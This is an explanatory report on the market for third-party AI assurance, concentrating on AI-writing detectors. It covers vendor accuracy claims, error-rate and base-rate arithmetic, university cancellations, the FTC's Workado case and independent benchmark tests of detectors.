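# Building a trustworthy market for third-party AI assurance tools

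## What is AI assurance, and who buys and sells it?

AI assurance means checking a claim about an AI system against stated criteria and reporting the result to people who will rely on it. For example, a hospital might want to buy software that reads chest scans, and the maker might claim that the software misses very few tumours. Assurance here would be a test of that claim by someone who knows how to run one, with a report that the hospital can read before signing. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and describes the activity as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. BCS, the British professional body for computing, likens the people who do this work to financial auditors, who verify a company's accounts from outside.

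Anyone who supplies such checks, whether a firm, a nonprofit or a single consultant, is an assurance provider. Whoever acts on the result is the relying party. Some providers sell checks on content rather than on systems. AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a text, were among the first of these products to sell widely. The markets for evaluations of AI models and audits of the companies behind them are newer and still taking shape. In *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute called the field fragmented and the efforts largely ad hoc.

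### What a check consists of

*The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes an assurance engagement as having three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. The parties are a practitioner who does the checking, a responsible party who answers for the subject matter, and the intended users of the report. In the hospital's case, the maker is the responsible party, the testing laboratory is the practitioner, and the hospital is the user, or relying party. The evidence might be the software's readings of several thousand scans for which doctors already know the diagnosis.

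The criteria need the most care. Nobody can check the claim that a product "works well" until somebody has decided how many missed tumours are too many, and in which patients. Criteria may come from a law, or the parties may write them for a particular user, but ICAEW asks that they be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The UK government is stricter and ties assurance to agreed technical standards, saying that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". By that test, much of the AI assurance now sold would count as advice, because many of the standards are new or unfinished.

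The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose framework the ICAEW guide explains, also requires at least one intended user other than the responsible party. A developer that tests a model only for the engineers who built it is therefore not providing assurance. Both parties can belong to the same company, for instance when managers are responsible for a system and the board relies on the report.

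### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, provides the usual labels for assessors, based on their relationship to what they assess. A company that tests its own chatbot carries out first-party assessment. A bank that tests the chatbot before buying it carries out second-party assessment, because it has an interest in using the product. A laboratory that is independent of the maker and has no such interest carries out third-party assessment. The standard also counts regulators who act for consumers as second parties.

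A consultant who acts on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party under these definitions. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and warns readers not to confuse the three labels with the parties to a contract. A laboratory can therefore be paid by the maker and still be a third party. The standard defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, so a laboratory's third-party status does not establish that it is impartial.

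Writers on AI use the term "third party" more loosely. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this could include another department of the same company, though they plainly mean assessors from outside the company.

The public seems to care about the distinction. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned focus groups with 35 people for its *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Participants cared as much about who did the assessment as about how it was done, and they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make. The sample was small, but this kind of distrust is common.

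### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

An evaluation tests what an AI model or system does, usually on a set of tasks. For example, British police forces needed to know how accurate live facial recognition was and whether it was biased, so they had the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, test it (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*). An evaluation can produce just a set of numbers, leaving the reader to decide whether they are good enough.

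An auditor gathers information about a system or an organisation and reports how far it meets requirements set beforehand. For example, an audit of a recruitment tool might check whether it favours men over women by more than a stated margin.

Certification is a third party's statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. For example, a company might obtain a certificate that the way it manages AI meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. If the company makes the same statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Such statements are not in themselves legal guarantees.

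In accreditation, an authoritative body examines an assessor, such as a testing laboratory or a certifier, and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for a particular kind of work. In the UK that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. At the time of DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was piloting accreditation for the organisations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

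People in the field use "audit", "assurance" and "assessment" in overlapping ways, so two firms that both offer an "AI audit" may be selling quite different work. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for a check on a system's outcomes, which is mostly done after release and is somewhat punitive. They use "assurance" for broader, more constructive work that also covers how the system is built and continues throughout its life. They acknowledge that other researchers call all of this "audit". The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), prefers "third-party assessment" as a general term for assessment, evaluation, auditing or verification by outsiders.

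### Who pays, and for what

AI assurance products fall roughly into tools, evaluations and audits. Tools are software that the customer runs, such as AI detectors, or programs that test an AI system automatically by running many inputs through it and recording where it fails. Evaluations of models are usually a service in which specialists design the tests and interpret the results. Audits of organisations examine documents, staff and management as well as the model.

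| Product | Who or what is under assessment | Who usually pays | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI detector | A text, and in effect its writer | The school, university or publisher that receives the text | The same school, university or publisher |
| Automated testing software | An AI system | The company that builds or uses the system | That company's own staff, sometimes its customers |
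| Model evaluation | An AI model or system | The developer, a prospective user, or a government | The developer, customers, regulators, the public |
| Audit of an organisation | A company's AI systems and how it manages them | The company under audit | Customers, insurers, regulators |

The relying party usually buys the detector. For example, a university pays for the software, runs it and acts on the result, and the student whose essay is checked has no say in the choice. The assessed party usually buys the audit. It chooses and pays the auditor, and hopes for a clean report to show to others, an arrangement known as assessed-party-pays. A company under audit may therefore have a reason to want a lenient auditor, whereas a university has no obvious reason to want a detector that gives wrong answers.

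The pattern has exceptions. ICAEW points out in its guidance to accountants that when a business wants assurance about a contractor that runs a service for it, the paying client is normally the user of the report. The police who commissioned the facial recognition tests were also buying as users. In that case the National Physical Laboratory subcontracted a private company, so even a purchase that looks simple can leave the payer several steps removed from whoever does the testing.

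Tools also make it harder to tell who the assessor is. When a university checks a student's work with a vendor's detector, the vendor supplies the instrument and the university does the assessing. In ISO/IEC's terms, that looks like second-party assessment, even if the vendor is independent of the student. Similarly, a developer that runs purchased testing software on its own model is doing first-party assessment.

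Companies that buy assurance have no single rule for who is responsible for it, and BCS finds the responsibility spread across risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams. According to DSIT, specialist providers sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and most customers want to protect their reputation. In defence and policing, the people Karner and colleagues interviewed gave more practical motives, including a shortage of in-house skills and the need to check what AI suppliers claim. DSIT also surveyed 1,347 business leaders and found that 94% were familiar with performance testing, 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

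### How to describe a tool's errors

A tool that either flags a case or lets it pass can make two kinds of error. An AI detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it misses. In a test of AI systems, a false positive is a sound system that the test fails, and a false negative is a faulty one that it passes. Lowering one rate usually raises the other. Most detectors compute a score and flag every text above some threshold, so a vendor that raises the threshold will wrongly flag fewer human-written texts but miss more AI-written ones.

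Both rates describe how the tool performs on texts whose origin is already known. A teacher with a flagged essay knows the tool's result but not whether an AI wrote the essay. To estimate how likely that is, she also needs the base rate, which is the share of all the texts examined that an AI wrote.

Call the base rate *b*, the false positive rate *p* and the false negative rate *m*. AI-written texts make up a share *b* of the total, and the tool catches a fraction 1 − *m* of them, so correct flags amount to *b*(1 − *m*) of all texts. Human-written texts make up the remaining 1 − *b*, and the tool wrongly flags a fraction *p* of those, which adds (1 − *b*)*p*. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives:

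**Share of flags that are correct = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*p*]**

Statisticians call this share the precision, or positive predictive value. It depends on *b*, which vendors cannot measure in a laboratory because it is a fact about the writers. Two schools can run identical software and get very different shares of correct flags because students at one use AI more than students at the other. As *b* shrinks towards zero, so does the share of correct flags, unless the false positive rate is exactly zero.

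"Accuracy", in the strict sense, is the share of all verdicts that are right, or *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*). It combines both error rates, weighted by the mix of texts in the test, so a buyer who has only an accuracy figure cannot calculate either rate.

### The size of the UK market

Most British writing on AI assurance cites the UK government's estimates of the sector's size. DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of what firms produce minus the inputs they buy in). It commissioned the estimate from Frontier Economics, whose report, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, compares the UK total with other countries' markets, adjusting for the size of each economy, and uses interviews with people in the industry to assess how far supply and demand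 fell short of their potential.

This count uses a broad definition of the market. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that also sell assurance, and 33 are what DSIT calls in-house adopters. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion total, or just over a third. AI developers are the largest group of suppliers and also among the main customers, and a developer that checks its own product is a first party. DSIT conceded in the roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market. The total therefore overstates, probably by a lot, what independent assessors earn.

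In other places DSIT drew the boundary tightly. It left out nonprofits, universities and research organisations because they do not sell commercial services, although some of them evaluate AI models. It described the technical products in the market as tools for assessing AI systems, so a program that assesses students' essays would not obviously count. The count is also uncertain. In the roadmap DSIT gave a figure of 524 companies and then, a few paragraphs later, credited its 2024 analysis with identifying 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without explaining how the two figures relate.

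The forecasts are rougher still. Frontier Economics projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, roughly 18% a year from the 2024 base. A year later, DSIT said the market could exceed £18.8 billion by the same date if "barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, and DSIT does not show in its roadmap how it derived the figure.

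## What did AI-detector vendors claim, and could buyers check it?

Researchers had built programs to detect machine-written text by 2019, but a large market for them grew only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Turnitin, which already sold plagiarism-checking software to schools and universities, added an AI detector in April 2023. By July, the detector had checked more than 65 million papers, and almost 98% of Turnitin's client institutions had switched it on, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also released a detector but withdrew it that summer because of its "low rate of accuracy", as The Hindu later reported.

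### What schools paid

CalMatters, a California news organisation, and The Markup, which is now part of it, obtained Turnitin purchase orders from about 60 colleges. The receipts in The Markup's *California colleges spend millions to catch plagiarism and AI* (2025) add up to more than $15 million across 57 institutions. That total covers plagiarism software as well as AI detection, and some of the receipts are much older than ChatGPT. California State University campuses paid Turnitin over $1.1 million in 2025, including $163,000, about 15%, in extra charges for AI detection.

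For most buyers, the detector was a cheap addition to a contract they already had. The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* reports that Cal State paid $2.71 per student for the basic product in 2025, and that Turnitin first offered the version with AI detection at $3.19. Only six campuses took it. Turnitin then offered a lower price if the whole system bought, the chancellor's office contributed about $100,200, and 16 more campuses got the detector at $3.12. Nothing in The Markup's account suggests that anyone at Cal State tested the detector's accuracy first. Once a college connects Turnitin to its online course system, the software scans every assignment by default, including those set by teachers who never asked for it.

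School districts bought detectors as well. NPR reported in December 2025 that Broward County in Florida, with more than 230,000 students, was paying Turnitin over $550,000 for three years. Shaker Heights, a small district in Ohio, was paying Turnitin's rival GPTZero about $5,600 a year for 27 teachers. In a national poll that NPR cites, more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used a detector in the previous school year. By 2026 the market had spread beyond education. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* describes the newer vendor Pangram's deals with the newsletter platform Substack, the news-rating company NewsGuard and a firm that scans manuscripts for publishers.

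### How a detector works

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the detector checks the probabilities of the words the writer used. The usual measure is perplexity, which is one divided by the average (geometric mean) probability of those words. If that average is one in ten, the perplexity is 10. AI systems tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests AI. However, people who write simply or to a formula also produce predictable text.

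Other detectors are trained classifiers. The developer collects texts by people and by AI, labels them, and trains a neural network to tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three products, describes Pangram as a classifier that does not use perplexity and says GPTZero relies on it. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), by Pangram's co-founder, says the company searches for human texts that resemble AI writing, generates similar AI texts, and trains the network on both. The training also penalises the network more for flagging a human text than for missing an AI one.

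With either method, somebody has to choose the threshold for a flag. Copyleaks, another vendor, lets customers choose among three settings. In its own September 2026 test, Copyleaks (2026) reported 0.16% false positives and 0.88% false negatives at the most cautious setting, and 0.66% and 0.49% at the most sensitive. Scores also differ in meaning between products. Turnitin's percentage is the share of a document that AI probably wrote, whereas GPTZero's is the probability that AI was used, so a teacher who switches between them could easily misread a score of 40%.

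Plagiarism software identified the source a student had copied, so the teacher could look at it, but an AI detector has no source to show.

### The claims

Turnitin told customers early on, in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*, that "if we say there's AI writing, we're very sure there is". *How AI Detection Benchmarking Works at GPTZero*, by GPTZero's founder and two colleagues (Tian, Cui and Adam), gives the detector's accuracy as 99%, with false positives of no more than 1%. GPTZero's later comparison, *GPTZero vs Copyleaks vs Originality* (Barlow and Napier), is undated, but it includes GPT-5, so it dates from August 2025 or later. Copyleaks advertises "over 99% accuracy" on its current sales page, *AI Detector*. Pangram published its first figures in its *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* and now advertises one false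 positive in 10,000 (Pangram, 2026).

GPTZero and Pangram have also tested rivals' products, and their figures for false positives do not match the ones those rivals publish:

| Product | The vendor's own figure | A rival's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Under 1% (May 2023); 0.51% in a later white paper | 2% (GPTZero, November 2023) |
| GPTZero | At most 1% (2024); 0.24% (undated) | 2.01% (Pangram, March 2025) |
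| Copyleaks | 0.30% (September 2026); 0.03% (sales page) | 5.26% (GPTZero, undated) |
| Pangram | 0.19% (undated); 0.01% (2025 and 2026) | None; GPTZero ranks itself ahead on accuracy (2026) |

The tests used different texts and software versions, so the gaps do not prove that anyone lied. But GPTZero and Pangram each came first in their own comparisons. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports that University of Chicago researchers found near-zero error rates for Pangram. GPTZero then objected that the researchers had read the wrong field of its output, reran the benchmark itself and announced that it had won.

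Barlow and Napier give Copyleaks an overall detection rate of 86.9%, but on the same page, the highest rate they list for any of fifteen AI models is 77.7%. An average cannot be higher than every number that goes into it, so the two results must describe different sets of texts, or one of them is wrong. The 0.03% on Copyleaks' sales page is a tenth of what the company measured at its default setting and well below what it measured at its most cautious one.

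Vendors also use "independent" loosely. Copyleaks' *AI Content Detector FAQs* (2023) refers to "independent testing by our QA and Data Science teams". The two teams may well work independently of each other, but both belong to Copyleaks, so their testing is first-party assessment in ISO/IEC terms.

### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, so two detectors that are each 99% accurate can differ greatly in how often they wrongly flag honest students. In GPTZero's table for November 2023, the company's 99% accuracy combined a 2% false positive rate with no false negatives. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector that missed 2% of AI texts but never flagged a human text would also be 99% accurate, and students who write their own essays would much prefer it.

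Even "false positive rate" can mean two things. Turnitin (2023) said its rate was under 1% for whole documents and about 4% for sentences. The document figure is the share of human-written documents that were flagged, which is the normal definition. But Turnitin explained the sentence figure as the share of *highlighted* sentences that a person wrote. That share depends on how much of the sample is AI text, so the two percentages are not comparable.

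A vendor can greatly raise or lower its detector's overall false-positive rate by choosing a different mix of test texts, without changing the software. In Copyleaks' 2026 test, the detector wrongly flagged 6 of 74,212 student essays but 828 of 115,893 articles, news items, blogs and social posts, a rate almost ninety times as high. Emi gives Pangram's false-positive rate as 0.004% for academic essays and 0.23% for recipes.

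A large test set is not enough either, as Emi shows with an early mistake at Pangram. The company had trained its model on Wikipedia articles, and the model did very well on a large set of articles held back for testing but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. The dataset had garbled the phonetic spelling of names in the human articles, and the model had learned to detect the garbling. Emi suspects that similar flaws explain many of other vendors' 99% claims.

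Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of under 1% applied only to documents in which its software found more than 20% AI writing. Turnitin found more false positives below that level and began marking those scores with an asterisk. It had considered hiding them, but teachers wanted to see them.

Detectors also need enough text. Seven weeks after launch, Turnitin raised its minimum from 150 words to 300 because longer texts gave better results. Copyleaks accepts anything over 350 characters, which is only a few sentences, and Pangram recommends at least a couple of hundred words.

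A result also applies only to the version of the detector tested and the AI models available at the time. When Pangram released version 3.3, it told customers that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human for the last few weeks. The false positive rate might not have changed during that time, so a customer tracking only that rate could have missed the problem.

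An average over all writers may also be inaccurate for some of them. Teachers and students most often raise concerns about people writing in a second language, whose vocabulary may be smaller and more repetitive. NPR calls the research on this limited and contradictory. Grammarly and similar programs now use AI to suggest wording, and Copyleaks warns users that such text may trigger a flag. Whether that flag is an error depends on what the school forbids, which the vendor does not know.

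### Why schools do not learn the error rate from use

A teacher cannot immediately tell whether an AI detector was right to flag an essay. The student may deny using AI, and the text usually doesn't prove it either way. A spam filter is easier to check because its user can open the junk folder and see at once whether the messages are spam.

Student confessions help a little in checking a detector's accuracy. John Grady, who teaches at Shaker Heights High School, told NPR that about 75% of the time, "if it was AI", the student admits it. But Grady talks to students only after their revision history has also looked suspicious, so the admissions do not measure the detector alone. He then lets them rewrite the essay for less credit, and an innocent student might take that offer to end the argument. Nobody asks students about AI-written essays that the software passes, so confessions do not reveal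 false negatives.

Formal hearings do not settle whether a student used AI either. At Washington State University, a third of the AI cases that went to hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the detector's output was the only evidence. Those findings mean only that the boards lacked proof, so some of the students may have used AI.

Copyleaks advises customers to test its product on their own kind of content. A university with an archive could use essays from before ChatGPT, which people certainly wrote. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance that the detector flags none of *n* such essays is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5% once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. So 300 old essays with no flags would be decent evidence for a rate under 1%. A school would need about 30,000 unflagged essays to support Pangram's claimed rate of one in 10,000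 in the same way.

Turnitin itself ran this check on 800,000 old papers when it found after launch that "real-world use is yielding different results from our lab". Buyers with an archive of old essays and someone to do the work could do the same. But the students who wrote those essays didn't have today's AI-assisted editors, and buyers would need to repeat the check with every new version of the detector. Outsiders had a harder time. When Bloomberg Businessweek set out to test detectors in 2024 for *Do AI Detectors Work?*, Turnitin declined to make its service available.

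### What a flag is worth

Even a school that knew both error rates would still need the base rate. Take 10,000 essays and a detector that catches 85% of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones:

| | 10% AI-written | 2% AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags (85%) | 850 | 170 |
| Human-written essays | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrong flags (1%) | 90 | 98 |
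| Share of flags that are correct | 850 of 940, or 90% | 170 of 268, or 63% |

In the first school, one flag in ten is wrong, and in the second, more than one in three.

No school knows its base rate, but it does know what share of essays the detector flags, and it can use that to put a rough limit on the share of flags that are wrong. With a false positive rate of 1%, wrong flags cannot exceed 1% of all essays. Turnitin flagged 10.3% of papers as at least one-fifth AI-written in its detector's first months. If its false positive rate was below 1%, no more than about one in ten of those flags was wrong. The second school in the table flags only 2.7% of its essays, so with a 1% false positive rate, up to 37% of its flags could be wrong.

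These results assume the vendor's 1% false-positive rate. If the rate were Pangram's 0.01%, the second school would have about one wrong flag instead of 98, and a teacher could trust a flag far more. So it matters whether a vendor's figure is true for that school's students.

Washington State did a simpler calculation when it cancelled Turnitin's detector in February 2026. Its vice provost, Davis (2026), told instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* that the software had checked 148,547 assignments in autumn 2024 and, at a false positive rate of 1%, had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them wrongly. Even if the 1% rate is right, this estimate is a little too high, because it treats every assignment as human-written. If AI had written a tenth of them, the number would be about 1,340. The rate is also Turnitin's claim, which the university had not measured, and Davis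 gives it as 1–2% and notes that it is disputed. Vanderbilt University had made the same kind of estimate in August 2023, about 750 wrong flags in 75,000 papers, in a statement quoted in Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026).

### Universities that switched detectors off

Vanderbilt disabled the detector that month. Davis lists six other large American universities that have banned detectors in misconduct cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. In Canada, the University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research that found detectors unreliable and biased against students whose first language is not English. Washington State kept Turnitin's plagiarism software, but Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) announced the end of the whole licence, citing budget, privacy, equity and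 doubts about how well the tool works now that students have generative AI.

Other institutions still pay for AI detectors, sometimes without much enthusiasm. In CalMatters' *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025), administrators from three California institutions defend their Turnitin licences but say they do not use the software in their own courses.

Switching off a detector also causes problems, and some of the people affected objected. *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on Washington State's faculty senate forum, complained that the university had removed the tool mid-semester without warning. It described substantial unauthorised use of AI across the campus, particularly in online courses and writing-heavy programmes, and too little support for the teachers dealing with it. After a university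 removes a detector with a 1% error rate, teachers still have to decide whether students wrote their essays.

### The Workado case

Officials did examine one vendor's accuracy claim. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, offered a free detector from November 2022 and later sold unlimited use for $49 a month, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised 98% accuracy, sometimes 98.3%, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. In the same advertising, it offered to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

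But according to the *Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, Workado took a free model from the internet rather than building or training its own. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They had also tested it on other kinds of text and published the results. Workado used the figure for academic text and did no testing of its own.

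On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of AI-written texts. The FTC, in a case about a misleading accuracy figure, mixed up this detection rate with accuracy. It announced an accuracy rate of 53% and said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair for AI-written text, but a coin toss would also flag half of all human texts. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts.

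Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from making any claim about how well its detectors work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep its test data, analyses, and reasons for thinking the test texts match what customers will submit. It also had to email subscribers about the settlement and must report to the FTC for several years. The order lasts 20 years. It includes no fine or refunds, but each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

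Workado does not have to publish the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the company's website. The final order omits this duty, although one of its definitions still refers to such a provision. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, argued that ordinary consumers cannot test accuracy claims and asked the FTC to require independent testing. A second group asked for independent testing and published performance figures. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough.

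The order binds only Workado and its successors. Other vendors were already subject to the general law against deceptive advertising, and they now have an example of what violates it. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing and will probably require details of training and testing. That may make advertisers more careful, but it does not give schools a new way to check a vendor's numbers. The FTC could win this case more easily because the model's makers had already published results that contradicted the advertisement. That advantage was unusual, since most vendors build their own models and choose what to publish.

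### "The start of a conversation"

Vendors answer much of this criticism by saying a score should not decide a case. Turnitin's vice-president for AI said in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that detection "should serve as a kick-off to a conversation". He added that the company accepts missing some AI text to keep false positives under 1%. Barlow and Napier call a flagged paper "the start of a conversation", and GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told NPR that his product is not "a punishment tool".

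This advice is sensible because a flag that is right 63% of the time is a reasonable basis for looking at how a student wrote an essay, as Grady does, but a poor one for punishing the student. Broward County likewise says that its teachers, not the software, make the final decision.

Teachers can follow the advice only if other evidence exists and they have time to look for it. Instructors at Washington State who brought hearing cases based on a detector alone apparently lacked the evidence or the time. A 17-year-old in Maryland told NPR that a teacher had lowered her grade after a detector gave a 30.76% probability of AI use, which on GPTZero's scale would mean that a person more likely wrote the text. She asked the teacher to try another detector and got no answer. The teacher later accepted that the work was hers, but the student now runs every assignment through several detectors before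 handing it in and rewrites whatever they flag, which takes about half an hour each time.

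## What did independent tests of detectors find, and why do they disagree?

Between 2023 and 2026, independent researchers reported false positive rates for AI detectors ranging from zero to 100%. Most of these results are probably right for the products and texts tested. They vary because detectors improved a great deal in those years, and because researchers tested different products on different writers and disagreed about what counted as a flag. By 2025, a school could buy a detector that almost never flagged human writing or one that flagged it much more often, and the makers of both advertised about the same accuracy.

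### The early tests

The best-known test is still from 2023, when Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers of English had written for the TOEFL, a language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. About a fifth of the essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and only two were flagged by none. The same detectors did far better on essays by American pupils writing in their first language. In *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, Anh Do (2026) blames the difference on the detectors' reliance on predictability.

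*Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) accepts that predictable prose could cause more false positives among non-native writers, but concludes that the evidence at the time was too limited to prove bias. The two groups of essays also differed in topic and purpose, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of language.

In the same year, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools, including Turnitin, and found a different weakness. The tools tended to call text human, so they missed a lot of AI writing, especially after someone had paraphrased it. In 2024, Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a benchmark with more than six million AI-written texts, many of which they had altered to fool detectors. Detectors often failed on the altered texts, and on texts from AI models they had not been trained on. RAID's AI texts come from models that are now old, but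 its human texts are still useful. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from RAID.

### The Chicago test

Two University of Chicago economists, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, wrote the Becker Friedman Institute paper that found near-zero error rates for Pangram. They released it in August 2025 and revised it in September without changing the main findings. They collected 1,992 texts that people had written before 2020, about half of them excerpts from novels and the rest news articles, blog posts, reviews and résumés. For each text, they had each of four AI models write one of similar length on the same topic. They then ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, a free detector from 2020.

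| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed | AI texts missed with false positives capped at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.8–23% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% |

The middle two columns show the results when Jabarian and Imas flagged every text that scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges cover the four AI models. RoBERTa missed very few AI-written texts only because it flagged nearly every text.

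A score of 0.5 means different things in different products, so Jabarian and Imas also propose a "policy cap". The buyer first sets the highest false positive rate it will accept. For each detector, the tester then finds a threshold that keeps the false positive rate on a set of human texts within that cap, and counts how many AI texts the detector misses at that threshold. The buyer can compare those miss rates fairly because every detector meets the same limit on false positives. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram still caught nearly all the AI texts. It missed fewer than it had at a threshold of 0.5, because it had made no false positives there and so had room to lower its threshold.

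GPTZero missed 100% of AI texts under the stricter cap, evidently because it gave 14 human texts the same top score that it gave AI texts. The cap allowed only nine human texts to be wrongly flagged. Any threshold high enough to clear the 14 would also clear the AI texts, so GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a 1% cap, which allows 19 errors, it missed at most 2.9% of any model's texts.

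GPTZero says the researchers used the wrong output field, one that averages the scores of single sentences, and should have used its verdict on the whole document. When it reran the test that way, it reported one false positive and 52 missed AI texts for itself, compared with one false positive and 85 missed AI texts for Pangram. The complaint seems reasonable, but the rerun used GPTZero's model from December 2025 and apparently Pangram's output from the original study, so GPTZero was comparing a newer product with an older one. Its figures for Originality.ai are also inconsistent. It lists 1,369 misses and a miss rate of 18.7%, which would require about 7,300 AI texts, but says it had only 6,879 results for that detector, including those for human texts.

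The Chicago test has other limits. It contains no student essays, although schools are the largest group of buyers. Jabarian and Imas also used the same texts to set the caps and to measure the errors, which makes every detector look slightly better than it is. They also tried a cap of 0.01%, the rate Pangram advertises, but 1,992 texts are too few to test it, because a single wrong flag among them is already a rate of 0.05%.

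### Other writers, including students

In June 2026 Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 495 passages by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%, and 16 of those were fiction.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied essays closer to student work, from applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They included three years of essays from before applicants could have used ChatGPT. Each applicant wrote five essays. Pangram labelled at least one essay "AI" for an average of 0.3% of these earlier applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8%, counting only its high-confidence verdicts. The rate per essay is lower, since every applicant had five chances of a wrong flag.

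Isley and colleagues also found no sign that detectors wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. Liang and colleagues had reported a false-positive rate of 61.3% for TOEFL essays. Better detectors probably explain much of the change, but the writers also differed. Applicants to a selective master's programme can revise an essay for weeks, whereas TOEFL candidates write under a time limit. The leading detectors may no longer have the bias that Liang and colleagues found, or it may persist for writers less fluent than these applicants.

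Do mentions another study in which a detector gave all 160 genuine student assignments an AI score of zero. The good results are therefore not limited to novels and news, although 160 is a small sample.

### What the better detectors still miss

Epoch AI tested three detectors on text written by AI models. Of 297 texts written from a plain request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", Pangram missed none, Originality.ai one and GPTZero two. Epoch AI then showed the models five passages by a particular author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, with each detector missing about a quarter of the imitations or more.

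Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested the same version of Pangram and got much worse results. They took abstracts that a leading scientific journal had published well before ChatGPT's release, and had 23 AI models reduce each one to its key points and write a new abstract from those points. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. But it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts.

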